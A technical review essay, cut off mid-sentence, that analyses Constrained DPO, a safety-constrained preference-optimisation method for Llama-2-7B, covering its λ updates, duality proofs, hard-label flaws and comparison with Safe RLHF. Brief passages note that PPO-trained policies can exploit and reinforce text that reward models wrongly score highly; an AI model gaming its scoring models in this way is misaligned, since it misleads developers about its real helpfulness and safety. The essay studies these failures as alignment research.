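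Each round relabels only the pairs whose flip points lie between the old λ and the new one. On test prompts, the reference model's costs had a standard deviation of 19.72, and its rewards had a standard deviation of 7.07. If cost and reward differences within pairs are in a similar ratio, a typical flip point is a few tenths, so even a small change in λ in that range could relabel many pairs. A λ of 0.4 does not mean that harm matters less than helpfulness, because the costs are on a larger scale than the rewards. Doubling all the costs would halve every flip point without changing which responses are harmful.

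When two responses have equal combined scores, the published relabeling rule selects the same response as both preferred and rejected. This flaw is harmless because the two terms in the DPO loss cancel and the pair contributes no gradient.

### Training within a round

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails so that the reference model could give both harmful and harmless answers, which let them measure how much Constrained DPO improved it. The fine-tuning probably also helps DPO, because a model trained on these answers should give the stored responses a reasonable probability.

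Liu and colleagues used the following settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Stored pairs | 15,000, chosen at random from BeaverTails |
| KL coefficient β | 0.1 |
| DPO steps per round | Up to 3,000 |
| Pairs per step | 16 (batches of 4, with gradients accumulated over 4 batches) |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 |
| Rounds | 15 |
| Starting λ | 0.5 |
| Step size α for λ | 0.04 |
| Cost limit | 0 |
| Responses generated per round | 4,000 (4 for each of 1,000 prompts) |
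| Sampling temperature | 1 |
| Maximum response length | 512 tokens |
| Hardware | One 40 GB A100 GPU |

At 16 pairs per step, 3,000 steps cover 48,000 pairs, or 3.2 passes through the training set. Fifteen full rounds would take 45,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues saved memory by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a trainable correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, here of rank 8, so a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trainable numbers instead of almost 16.8 million.

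The corrections may have covered less of the model than intended. The settings name seven types of layer, but four of these (out_proj, fc_in, fc_out and wte) do not occur in the standard Hugging Face version of Llama 2. If Liu and colleagues used that version, LoRA changed only the query, key and value matrices in the attention layers. That would give about 6.3 million trainable parameters, less than 0.1% of the model. Training so few parameters can still change the policy's behavior a great deal, but the policy may not be able to match the ideal one that the theory assumes.

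Each round seems to start again from the fine-tuned reference model, though Liu and colleagues never say so explicitly. They write that every iteration updates the current policy, which could mean that training continues from the previous round's weights. However, their settings list the reference model as the starting model for both DPO training and the overall loop.

If training did continue from the previous weights while the DPO loss kept the original reference model, the ideal result of each round would be unchanged. But 3,000 steps might not reach it, so the actual policy would depend on earlier values of λ as well as the current one.

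Replacing the reference model after each round would be a much larger change. Each round tilts its reference model toward responses with high combined scores, and the tilts would accumulate. After two rounds with multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, the ideal policy would be proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2r(x,y)-(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the same as training once with the average of the two multipliers and half the KL coefficient. After 15 rounds, the effective coefficient would fall from 0.1 to less than 0.007, and the policy could drift much further from the original model. Safe RLHF replaces its reference model, but only between its three large rounds. In Constrained DPO as Liu and colleagues describe it, the DPO loss always uses the original reference model, so this accumulation does not occur.

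### Rollouts without reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues correctly say that their method does not use reinforcement learning, but it still generates new responses. DPO trains only on stored pairs, and the trained policy may give very different answers, so its average cost cannot be measured from the stored responses. After each round, Liu and colleagues therefore choose 1,000 training prompts at random, generate four responses to each, and score the responses. Over 15 rounds this makes 60,000 new responses, twice the number stored in the training set.

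They would have preferred to use every training prompt and many more responses, but thought this would take too much computation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, object that even the smaller procedure requires training another policy for each estimate of the slope. They instead estimate the slope from responses collected in advance.

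Constrained DPO differs from Safe RLHF mainly in how it uses rollouts. In Safe RLHF, PPO uses each new response to adjust the probabilities of its tokens. Constrained DPO averages the reward and cost of 4,000 responses. It uses the average cost to update λ and both averages to help select the final model, but it never adds the responses to the training data. The method avoids policy-gradient learning, with its critics, advantages and clipping, but still has to generate responses.

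This makes training simpler, but it also limits how the method can correct mistakes. Suppose the policy starts giving a kind of harmful answer that does not appear in the stored pairs. If the cost model recognizes those answers, the average cost rises and λ increases. The next round puts more weight on avoiding the harms that do appear in the stored pairs. This may also discourage the new kind of answer, but only if the policy generalizes to it from the stored examples. In Safe RLHF, PPO would lower the probability of the new answer directly.

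Training only on stored responses also gives constrained DPO fewer opportunities to exploit errors in the scoring models. PPO can find and reinforce unusual text that the reward model wrongly scores highly, whereas constrained DPO learns only from scoring errors on a fixed set of responses. The trained policy can still produce unfamiliar text, and the scoring models may then misjudge its average reward and cost.

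### How precise is the cost estimate?

The average cost comes from a sample, so it has some random error. The model that Liu and colleagues selected had costs with a standard deviation of 16.70 on test prompts. With that standard deviation, the average over a round's 4,000 responses would have a standard error of about 0.26 if the responses were independent. Responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, though, and the standard error would be about 0.53 if all four responses to each prompt had the same cost. With a step size of 0.04, this adds an error of about 0.01 to 0.02 to each update of λ.

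That is accurate enough to find roughly the right λ, but the error matters more when the algorithm checks whether a policy meets the limit. A policy whose true average cost is 0.2 could easily have a measured cost below zero. Choosing the policy with the highest reward makes such mistakes more likely, because reward and cost tend to rise together near the limit. Average costs may also be lower on the training prompts than on new ones, so a separate test is necessary. Liu and colleagues ran one with 2,000 prompts and five responses to each.

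The standard deviation of 16.70 also means that an average close to zero includes many responses with high costs. Tulane University's *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Fine-Tuning and Decoding* describes a later project in which Zheng and Liu plan to use conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome among the worst cases. For instance, a developer could limit the average cost of the most harmful 5% of responses. The developer could estimate that average from the 4,000 responses already generated in each round, although only 200 of them would count toward it. The DPO step would also need a different way of ranking pairs.

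### Adjusting λ and choosing the final model

Whether 15 updates are enough depends on how strongly the average cost reacts to λ. On test prompts, the average cost was 12.45 for ordinary DPO (λ = 0), −0.58 for λ = 0.4, and −9.47 for λ = 1. The cost fell by about 33 per unit of λ between 0 and 0.4, and by about 15 per unit between 0.4 and 1.

Near the right value of λ, one update multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − αs, where s is this rate of decrease. With α at 0.04, the factor is −0.3 if s is 33 and 0.4 if s is 15. A negative factor means that λ overshoots the right value. In both cases the error shrinks by at least 60% per round, so a few rounds should bring λ close to the right value. If s is 33, a step size above about 0.06 could make the error grow, so the chosen step size was suitable but did not leave a large margin.

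This rough calculation agrees with the training run. Liu and colleagues report that λ settled at around 0.4 after several rounds, and that rounds 8 and 9 reached the best value. They used one random seed, so it is unclear how much λ would vary between runs.

The algorithm returns the best saved policy instead of the last one, which makes it less sensitive to oscillation. In the example with three pairs, λ never settled, but the algorithm still had a policy that met the limit. If every saved policy exceeds the limit, the algorithm has none to select, and the developer would need to run more rounds or start with a larger λ.

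Huang and colleagues criticize the published algorithm for omitting the lower bound of zero on λ from its update. If ordinary DPO already produces a model well below the cost limit, λ should be zero. Without the lower bound, λ becomes negative, and the combined score starts to reward harmful responses. The updates would keep lowering λ until the average cost rose to the limit, making the model needlessly more harmful. Choosing the final policy by its reward offers some protection, because the saved policies may include one from a round when λ was still close to zero.

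The flaw probably had no effect on the reported experiment. Ordinary DPO's average cost was far above the limit, so the right λ was positive. λ started at 0.5, and the first update would have made it negative only if the average cost had been below −12.5. Anyone implementing the method should still add the lower bound, which takes one line of code.

### Memory and training time

Liu and colleagues present the use of a single 40 GB GPU as one of the method's main advantages over Safe RLHF. Constrained DPO does save memory, because it does not need the policy, reward model and cost model loaded at the same time. At about 14 GB each, the three would take about 42 GB together. The developer can score the stored responses first, unload the scoring models, train the policy, generate responses, and then load the scoring models again one by one. LoRA saves more memory because turning off the trained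 corrections restores the reference model, so the developer does not need a second copy.

Du and colleagues still count Constrained DPO as needing three trained models, since it uses a reward model and a cost model to train the policy. Liu and colleagues downloaded the reward and cost models, so they didn't have to train them for their experiment. A developer with a different definition of harm would have to do that training.

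The saving in time is less certain, because the method trains a policy 15 times and Liu and colleagues do not report how long this took. Liang and colleagues needed an hour on eight H100 GPUs to train each of their DPO baselines, and 19 hours for Safe RLHF. If each round of Constrained DPO also took an hour on that hardware, 15 rounds would take 15 hours, plus the time to generate responses for measuring the cost. The rounds probably needed much less computation than that, since all of them ran on a single older GPU. But a developer who wanted larger training runs could lose most of the time saved by replacing PPO, unless a better starting value of λ reduced the number of rounds.

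## What Constrained DPO proves, and where its practice departs

Liu and colleagues prove that the constrained problem has strong duality, that DPO on suitably relabeled pairs finds the best policy for a fixed λ, and that this policy's average cost gives the slope of the dual function. These results are correct apart from some small errors in the printed statements, but they describe an ideal procedure with unlimited data and exact training. The published implementation also uses hard labels, for which the DPO result does not hold.

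### Strong duality over distributions

The duality proof relies on the objective being concave in the response probabilities. The KL penalty makes it strictly concave, so each λ has exactly one best policy, and at the right λ that policy solves the constrained problem. Without the penalty, the best policy would always produce the response with the highest combined score. Strong duality would still hold, but several policies could tie at the right λ, and maximizing the combined score would not identify the one that meets the limit.

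The printed version of Slater's condition is missing a minus sign, so it allows an average cost up to ε above the limit. Suppose the two-response example from the background section had a cost limit of −3. The safest policy always answers B and has a cost of −2, so no policy would meet the limit. The printed condition would still hold with ε = 1, but the dual function would have no lowest point and the updates would raise λ forever. Huang and colleagues state the condition correctly for their version of the problem, with a strict inequality.

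The duality statement contains a second slip. Liu and colleagues define a constraint function that already subtracts the cost limit, then require it to be at most the cost limit instead of at most zero. The two requirements are the same when the limit is 0, as it was in their experiment. Strict feasibility was not a problem there either, since the model trained with λ = 1 had an average cost of −9.47 on test prompts.

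A larger gap between theory and practice comes from moving from distributions to neural networks. Averaging the probabilities of two policies gives a policy whose average cost is halfway between theirs, but averaging the weights of two networks is not guaranteed to do the same. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction between distributions and model parameters central to its method.

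### When relabeled DPO finds the best policy

The equivalence proof fixes λ and starts with an arbitrary score s(x, y). Let π_s be the policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(s(x, y)/β). The partition function cancels within each pair, so the Bradley-Terry loss of s equals the DPO loss of π_s on the same data. Any policy π that gives every response nonzero probability can be written as π_s by setting s = β log(π/π_ref). Therefore, if s minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, π_s minimizes the DPO loss.

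The minimizing score must also be r − λc, so Liu and colleagues assume that the labels are drawn with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for this score and that the dataset is large enough to recover it. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then π*_λ, the solution to the penalized problem.

The paper adapts its argument from a more general result. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO and RLHF are equivalent even for preferences that do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. They assume that the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimizer, to exclude datasets for which the loss keeps falling as some scores go to plus or minus infinity. Hard labels produce such datasets.

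The assumption of a large dataset also combines two requirements. Each pair needs many sampled labels, or the training data will not show how strong the preference is. The pairs must also connect all the responses the policy could give, or some responses' scores will be undetermined. The experiment's 15,000 pairs, with one hard label each, meet neither requirement.

### The slope formula and the missing guarantees

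Liu and colleagues derive the slope of the dual function with the chain rule, setting the derivative of J with respect to the policy to zero at the optimum. Strictly speaking, this derivative is not zero. For the probability of any one response, it works out to

$$\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)-\beta,$$

which is the same number for every response to a prompt. The formula is still right because probabilities sum to one. When λ changes, the gains of some responses equal the losses of others, so the total effect through the policy is zero.

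The formula requires the exact best policy for λ, and real training only comes close. Suppose that it produces a policy π whose value of J is δ below the best value for the current λ. If λ changes to λ′ while π stays the same, J changes by −(λ′ − λ) times the cost gap. The dual function at λ′ is at least as high as the value that π achieves there, so

$$g(\lambda')\;\ge\;g(\lambda)-\delta-(\lambda'-\lambda)\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]-C_{\mathrm{limit}}\big).$$

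The measured cost gap is what optimization theory calls an approximate subgradient. With small steps and a non-negative λ, descent using approximate subgradients can bring g to within about δ of its minimum. Constrained DPO could have this kind of guarantee if δ were bounded, but Liu and colleagues do not bound δ for finite data, a limited number of training steps or a restricted set of weights. They also do not analyze the noise in the cost estimate or prove how many rounds the method needs.

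Huang and colleagues prove a convergence rate for descent on the exact dual function, assuming bounded costs and a strictly feasible policy. They also assume that the cost varies between responses to the same prompt, because otherwise changing λ would have no effect. Once λ is close to the right value, each further digit of accuracy takes about the same number of steps. Their proof requires λ to stay at or above zero, a constraint that the printed Constrained DPO algorithm omits.

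Du and colleagues list four works, including their own, that guarantee the performance of the trained policy, and Constrained DPO is not among them. Constrained DPO follows a convergent method, but nobody has proved that the implemented version converges.

### What hard labels do to the DPO loss

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels should ideally be sampled, and say they used hard labels to reduce computation. Sampling one label per pair would take almost no extra computation, since the scores are already stored, so they may have been thinking of the larger dataset needed to represent the probabilities well.

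To see the difference, take a pair in which the better response has a combined score 0.5 higher than the other, and let β be 0.1, as in the experiment. The Bradley-Terry model prefers the better response with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. Let h be the log-ratio gap, which measures how much training has shifted the odds toward the better response:

$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

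With many sampled labels, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(βh) equals 62%, which means βh ≈ 0.5 and, with β = 0.1, h ≈ 5. If the reference model gave the two responses equal probability, the trained policy would make the better one about 148 times as likely as the other. With a hard label, the loss is −log σ(βh), which has no minimum because it keeps falling as h grows.

| Log-ratio gap h | Loss with a hard label | Average loss with sampled labels |
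|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 1.89 |

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) describes the same behavior in terms of probability. Minimizing the DPO loss makes each recorded preference as likely as possible compared with a baseline in which both responses are equally good and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With a hard label, the loss approaches zero only as the gap goes to infinity.

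Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that in ordinary DPO, if annotators always prefer one response to another, only an infinite difference in reward fits the Bradley-Terry model. The optimal policy then never gives the other response, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves. The same thing can happen by chance when annotators prefer a response only 80% of the time, because if the dataset contains a single comparison of the pair, the recorded preference rate may well be 100%.

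They tested this on a toy problem with three responses, a, b and c, and one recorded comparison for each pair. a beat both others, and b beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put essentially all the probability on a at every KL strength they tried. If annotators sometimes disagreed, more comparisons would help by bringing the recorded preference rate closer to the true one. Constrained DPO would not benefit from more labels for the same pair, because its rule always gives the same hard label for a given λ.

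Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that standard RLHF is less vulnerable because reward models underfit such data. Regularization keeps their scores finite, so the KL penalty can still hold the policy near the reference model. Constrained DPO's reward and cost models also give finite scores, but a hard label records only which response has the higher combined score. The method therefore spends compute on these models without getting this protection.

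*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) shows that the preferred response can lose probability too. The result assumes that no response occurs in more than one pair and that the policy is flexible enough to set every probability separately. A policy then minimizes the DPO loss if it gives the rejected responses zero probability and each preferred response any probability above zero, so almost all the probability can move to text outside the data. Changing β affects how quickly training approaches such a policy, but not where it ends up.

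Losing the intermediate policies matters most when the policy must meet a cost limit. In the two-response example, no λ produces the required cost of 0. Hard labels mark A as preferred when λ is below 1/3 and B when it is above, so a fully trained policy either always chooses A, with a cost of 4, or always chooses B, with a cost of −2. At exactly 1/3, the scores tie and the pair contributes no gradient, so the policy stays at the reference model, with a cost of 1.

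The algorithm would return the policy that always chooses B. Its reward is 0 and its KL penalty is 0.693, so its penalized value is −0.693, compared with 0.610 for the correct policy. The problem would have these same policies without a KL penalty, so hard labels bring back the ties that strict concavity had removed.

### Why λ could still settle

Real training differs from this example in ways that favor the method. With 15,000 pairs, a small change in λ flips only some of the labels, and the network's shared weights smooth the result further. Suppose the network cannot distinguish 100 similar pairs, and the more helpful response has the higher combined score in 60 of them. Training on these pairs then has much the same effect as labeling each one with a 60% preference for the more helpful response.

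This makes intermediate policies possible but does not restore the equivalence. The 60% depends on how the flip points are spread and on which pairs the network treats as similar, whereas under the theory it should depend on the score gap within each pair. The trained policy may offer a good trade-off without being the solution to the penalized problem for the stated β.

Training also stops long before the log-ratio gaps become infinite, and LoRA restricts how far the policy can move. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard defense against this kind of overfitting. But with early stopping, the number of steps helps determine the policy, so β no longer fully describes the penalty for drifting.

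Early stopping can also affect pairs unevenly. Fisch and colleagues analyzed a simplified language model that ignores word order and found that the preferred response's probability falls fastest when the two responses in a pair share most of their words. Stopping early enough to protect such pairs may undertrain the model on pairs whose responses differ more.

The best evidence for the method is that λ did settle, at around 0.4. Any jumps between policies were therefore too small to keep λ moving widely, at least in the one reported run. But the reported numbers also suggest that the trained policies were not close to the theoretical optimum. For the exact best policy, the second derivative of the dual function that Huang and colleagues calculate implies

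$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\lambda}[c]\;=\;-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*_\lambda}(c(x,y))\big],$$

where the variance is between responses to the same prompt. On test prompts, the average cost fell by about 15 to 33 per unit of λ. With β at 0.1, this corresponds to a variance of only 1.5 to 3.3 within a prompt. The selected model's costs had a total variance of about 279, so nearly 99% of it would have to come from differences between prompts.

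That seems unlikely for responses sampled at a temperature of 1, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of the spread to the diversity of responses. If even a tenth of the variance were within prompts, the average cost of an exactly optimal policy would change by about 280 per unit of λ. With a step size of 0.04, an update would then turn a small error in λ into one about ten times as large in the opposite direction. λ may have settled because the trained policies changed much less with λ than the theory predicts. The five test responses per prompt would be enough to check this, since they give an estimate of the variance within each prompt.

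### Repairing the labels

The simplest repair is to weight each possible label by its probability. Let Δ_λ = Δr − λΔc be the first response's combined score minus the second's, and let p_λ = σ(Δ_λ). With h now measured in favor of the first response, the loss for the pair becomes

$$-\,p_\lambda\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-p_\lambda)\log\sigma(-\beta h).$$

Its minimum is at h = Δ_λ/β, as the theory requires. In the two-response example, with λ at 0.449, A then has a probability of one third and the policy's average cost is 0.

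The weighted label also changes smoothly with λ. If the more helpful response in a pair has a cost 10 points higher than the other, its label probability is 88% when λ is 0.2 below the flip point, 50% at the flip point and 12% when λ is 0.2 above it. Pairs with large combined gaps hardly change, since a gap of 5 already gives a probability of 99.3%. The weighted label therefore matters most for pairs near their flip points, and these pairs determine how the policy responds to λ.

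Sampling one label per pair and keeping it throughout a round would be less effective. A flexible network could still fit each sampled label with an infinite gap, and some of those labels would favor the worse response. To prevent this, the developer would have to draw new labels on every pass through the data or have enough similar pairs for the network to learn an average. Weighted labels avoid the problem with almost no extra computation.

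*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) recommends applying the Bradley-Terry formula to an off-the-shelf reward model's scores to obtain the probabilities that its robust form of DPO needs. According to *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), however, its robust loss becomes the standard DPO loss, with no additional regularization, when the labels are binary. Putting such a loss into Constrained DPO would therefore change nothing as long as the labels stayed binary.

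Other fixes give the log-ratio gap, h, a finite target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with the squared difference between h and 1/(2β). In their toy problem, the policy stayed near the reference model when the KL penalty was strong. *C2-DPO* (2025) attributes this protection to IPO's implicit soft labels and argues that adding soft labels to the usual cross-entropy loss would also provide it.

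However, IPO's fixed target does not solve the problem of the cost limit. It sets the same target gap whether a pair's combined scores are nearly equal or very different. In the two-response example, the trained policy would choose A with probability 0.62 when λ is below 1/3, for an average cost of 1.73, and with probability 0.38 when λ is above 1/3, for an average cost of 0.27. Both policies are moderate, but both exceed the cost limit, so λ would rise indefinitely.

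The target should therefore depend on the scores. In reward model distillation, Fisch and colleagues use a squared loss to train the policy so that βh matches the difference between the two responses' scores. They prove that the minimizer is the optimal policy if every prompt and every pair of responses has a nonzero probability of appearing in the data. Using r − λc as the score would remove relabeling from constrained DPO, because changing λ would change the targets directly.

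A finite target can still be extreme, since with β at 0.1 a combined gap of 5 points gives h = 50, which multiplies the odds between the responses by e⁵⁰. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* points out that preferences determine only the ratio between the optimization scale and the preference scale, so neither has a clear meaning until the developer fixes the scale of the rewards. Anyone who repairs the labels should therefore choose β together with the scale of the reward and cost models. The step size for λ may also need to be smaller, because policies closer to the theory could respond more strongly to λ.

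A developer could also keep the hard labels and use several of the saved policies. In the two-response example, if λ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, λ soon cycles through 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The corresponding policies choose B, B and A. Picking one of the three at random for each answer gives A with probability one third, which meets the limit exactly. But one of these policies always gives the unsafe response, and a developer may reasonably refuse to deploy it.

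Tests of these repairs have used ordinary preference learning, without a cost limit or an updated multiplier. Fisch and colleagues trained summarization models on 30,000 pairs, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary was preferred from 20% to 80%. Distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and better on biased data, especially with a penalty for uncertainty about the reward model.

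The more recent evidence is mixed. *ADPO* (2025) compares hard and soft labels in 12 synthetic scenarios, and hard labels did better in seven. They did best when the noise was heavy, adversarial or prone to extreme values, while soft labels did better in two of the three scenarios with a shift in the data distribution. But the largest single improvement came from soft labels under the heaviest noise, where they scored 0.725 against 0.675 for hard labels.

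These results do not show whether hard or weighted labels are better for constrained DPO. A hard label can help when the aim is to identify the better response despite noisy annotations, but constrained DPO also needs the right probability for each response, because those probabilities determine the average cost. One could test this directly by training on the same stored scores with each type of label and comparing how smoothly the average cost changes with λ.

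### What stored pairs cannot teach

Improving the labels in a dataset does not add the responses it lacks. Suppose a dataset contains two unsafe answers to a prompt, with costs of 6 and 3, but no safe refusal, which would have a cost of −4. DPO can learn to prefer the less harmful answer, but its loss depends only on the odds between the two stored answers. The loss is therefore the same whether the policy refuses 1% or 99% of the time.

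Suppose the first answer has a reward of 3 and the second a reward of 1. At λ = 1, their combined scores are −3 and −2. With β = 1 and a reference model that considers them equally likely, the second answer should be about 2.7 times as likely as the first. The policy's average cost is 3.7 if it refuses 1% of the time and −3.9 if it refuses 99% of the time, yet both policies fit the pair perfectly. Raising λ strengthens the preference for the less harmful answer over the other, but gives the policy no information about refusing.

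Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example with three possible responses, one of which never appears in the data. Infinitely many policies minimize the IPO loss in this example, because the data determine only the ratio between the other two responses' probabilities. Finite targets therefore do not remove the need for data that cover the possible responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism of both IPO and DPO, which can keep the ratio within a pair near the reference model's ratio while the policy as a whole moves far from the reference model.

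The labels also contain no information about whether a response is safe in absolute terms. A pair with costs of 6 and 3 gets the same label as a pair with costs of −1 and −4 if the reward difference is the same. The cost model's zero point affects training only through the measured average cost, which affects λ.

Pairs of two unsafe responses are probably common in the training data. About 55% of BeaverTails labels are "unsafe", so if each response's safety were independent of the other's, both would be unsafe in about 30% of pairs, or roughly 4,500 of the 15,000 used for training. The real share may well be higher, since responses to the same provocative prompt tend to be alike.

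Shared weights make this less serious in practice. A network that learns to refuse a request for one illegal drug will probably also refuse similar requests, even if their stored pairs contain only unsafe answers. The low average cost at λ = 1 shows that the safer behavior Constrained DPO learned carried over to test prompts, but the equivalence proof does not account for this generalization.

The surest remedy is to collect new responses. Du and colleagues extend their own method with online exploration, in which a bonus rewards the policy for trying responses that the data cover poorly, and prove bounds that no longer depend on the coverage of the original dataset. For constrained DPO, a smaller change would help. The developer already generates and scores enough responses in each round to form 6,000 new pairs. Adding these pairs to the next round's training data would let the policy learn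 from its current mistakes without extra generation or scoring. If all four responses to a prompt are unsafe, though, the new pairs have the same gap as the old ones, and the developer has to write a safe response or obtain one from another model.

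## Constrained DPO measured against Safe RLHF

To test Constrained DPO, Liu and colleagues chose 2,000 prompts at random from the BeaverTails test set. Each model gave five responses per prompt, 10,000 in total, which the Beaver reward and cost models scored. For Safe RLHF, Liu and colleagues downloaded Beaver-v1, the first-round model, instead of running the method themselves. In the table, SFT (supervised fine-tuning) is their reference model, Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on BeaverTails.

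| Model | Average reward | Standard deviation | Average cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.78 | 7.07 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO (λ = 0) | 6.16 | 6.15 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | 6.01 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | 5.79 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | 5.59 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

Ordinary DPO earned the highest reward but made the model more harmful than it was before training. Both versions of Constrained DPO brought the average cost below the limit of 0 and still earned more reward than the reference model. Liu and colleagues conclude that their method achieves significantly higher rewards than Safe RLHF under the same safety constraint.

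The λ = 0.4 model's average reward is 3.87 points higher than Beaver-v1's, or about two thirds of a standard deviation. With this many responses, the gap is more than 20 times its standard error, so chance in sampling the prompts and responses cannot explain it. But the two models differ in more than their training algorithm.

### How much the search for λ contributed

The training curve shows that λ changes little, starting at 0.5 and settling near 0.4. Linear interpolation between the two Constrained DPO models in the table suggests that a model trained with λ = 0.5 would have an average cost of about −2.1 and an average reward of about 4.0. The first policy would therefore have met the cost limit, and one update would have lowered λ to about 0.42. By this estimate, the whole search for λ raised the average reward by only about 0.2 points.

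The run therefore shows that λ stays near a good value once it is there. It gives little evidence about whether 15 rounds are enough when the developer starts with a poor guess. Starting one run at 0 and another at 2 would have tested this.

The λ = 1 model presumably comes from a separate run with λ fixed. The average cost is already negative at λ = 0.5, so the updates would have moved λ down, away from 1.

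### Reward at similar costs

Beaver-v1 and the λ = 0.4 model both satisfy the constraint, but Beaver-v1 is more than 11 points below the limit. Helpfulness and safety conflict on many of these prompts, so Beaver-v1's lower reward is probably due in part to its being safer than the constraint required.

This also means that Beaver-v1 is not close to solving the constrained problem on these prompts. The best policy has an average cost exactly at the limit unless the right λ is zero, in which case it ignores cost, which Beaver-v1 clearly does not do. Dai and colleagues trained it with a limit of 0, but on different prompts, and PPO may have stopped before λ fell far enough for the average cost to rise to the limit.

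The λ = 1 model gives a fairer comparison. Its average cost is 2.17 points higher than Beaver-v1's, and its average reward is 2.51 points higher. Lowering its cost to Beaver-v1's level would erase the reward advantage only if each point of cost reduction lost about 1.16 points of reward. Between λ = 0.4 and λ = 1, each point lost only 0.15. That loss should grow as the policy becomes safer, but it would have to grow a lot to erase the advantage. On the Beaver scores, then, the Constrained DPO models offer a better trade-off than Beaver-v1.

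This result compares particular models that had different starting points. Beaver-v1 started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a general instruction-following model. Constrained DPO started from Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on BeaverTails, the dataset that also supplied the test prompts. A stronger base model with practice on this kind of prompt could account for some or all of the higher reward.

The starting models may be more similar than their names suggest, because Alpaca-7B generated the BeaverTails responses that the Llama 2 model was trained to imitate. Constrained DPO with λ = 0.4 raised its starting model's reward by 2.48 points and cut its cost by 11.21, but there are no matching figures for Safe RLHF because the table omits Alpaca-7B. Including it would have taken little work and removed much of the uncertainty in the comparison.

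The training and test data may also overlap. Liu and colleagues say they fine-tuned the reference model on the entire BeaverTails dataset. If that includes the test split, the model was trained on answers to the test prompts, which would improve the results in every row of the table except Beaver-v1. They may have meant only the training split.

A better comparison would train both methods from the same model, on the same prompts, with several limits and random seeds instead of one of each. Liu and colleagues planned to add Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 when those models became available. This would have strengthened the baseline, but the starting models would still have differed.

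### Who grades the answers

The reward and cost models that graded the test responses also produced the training labels for Constrained DPO and the cost estimates for its λ updates. Liu and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because Safe RLHF used the same scoring models. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out which method scores better. But if the reward model overrates some kind of answer, a method can learn to produce it and get the inflated score again at test time.

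Later experiments show that how safe a method appears can depend partly on the judge. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, Liang and colleagues found Safe RLHF far safer than two DPO baselines according to the Beaver cost model. GPT-4o's harmlessness scores also favored Safe RLHF, at 8.44 against 5.94 and 6.53 for the baselines. But Perspective API, which detects toxic language, rated Safe RLHF's responses the most harmful of the three. Perspective API is not necessarily the better judge, because toxic language is only one kind of harm and a polite answer can still explain how to commit a crime.

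Human ratings raise a bigger doubt about helpfulness. *SafeDPO* describes an experiment in which five annotators rated responses to 100 questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, with two responses per question from each model:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

The Beaver reward model and GPT-4 both rated the SFT model less helpful than the SafeDPO model, but the annotators rated the SFT model much more helpful. The paper attributes the disagreement to the annotators being given a different definition of helpfulness from the dataset's. Constrained DPO's gain of 2.48 reward points over its own SFT model could likewise disappear or become a loss if people judged how well each response answered the question.

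Replacing the Beaver models with a general-purpose language model would not fully solve the problem either. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports a correlation of 0.73 between GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings across methods and values of λ, compared with 0.13 between the Beaver scores. A judge that treats safe answers as helpful will miss the trade-off these methods are supposed to manage. Human ratings from separate questions about helpfulness and harm would be the most useful evidence.

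The same paper also has a better-controlled comparison between PPO and a DPO method. Safe RLHF and SafeDPO both started from a Llama-3.2-3B model fine-tuned on the Alpaca data, and the Beaver models that graded them were not the ones used in training. Safe RLHF had the best trade-off of all the methods tested, whether the Beaver models or GPT-4o-mini did the grading. In the human ratings above, which also used a shared starting model, Safe RLHF and SafeDPO were nearly tied.

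These results make it doubtful that DPO methods generally produce better final models than PPO, but they do not show where Constrained DPO would rank. Neither Liang and colleagues' experiments nor the inference-time paper includes it as a baseline, and *SafeDPO* cites it but omits it from the main comparison. SafeDPO's results are a poor substitute because SafeDPO enforces a stricter constraint.

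### Whether the average meets the limit

The selected model's average cost of −0.58 is close enough to zero that sampling error matters. If all 10,000 responses were independent, the standard error of the average would be

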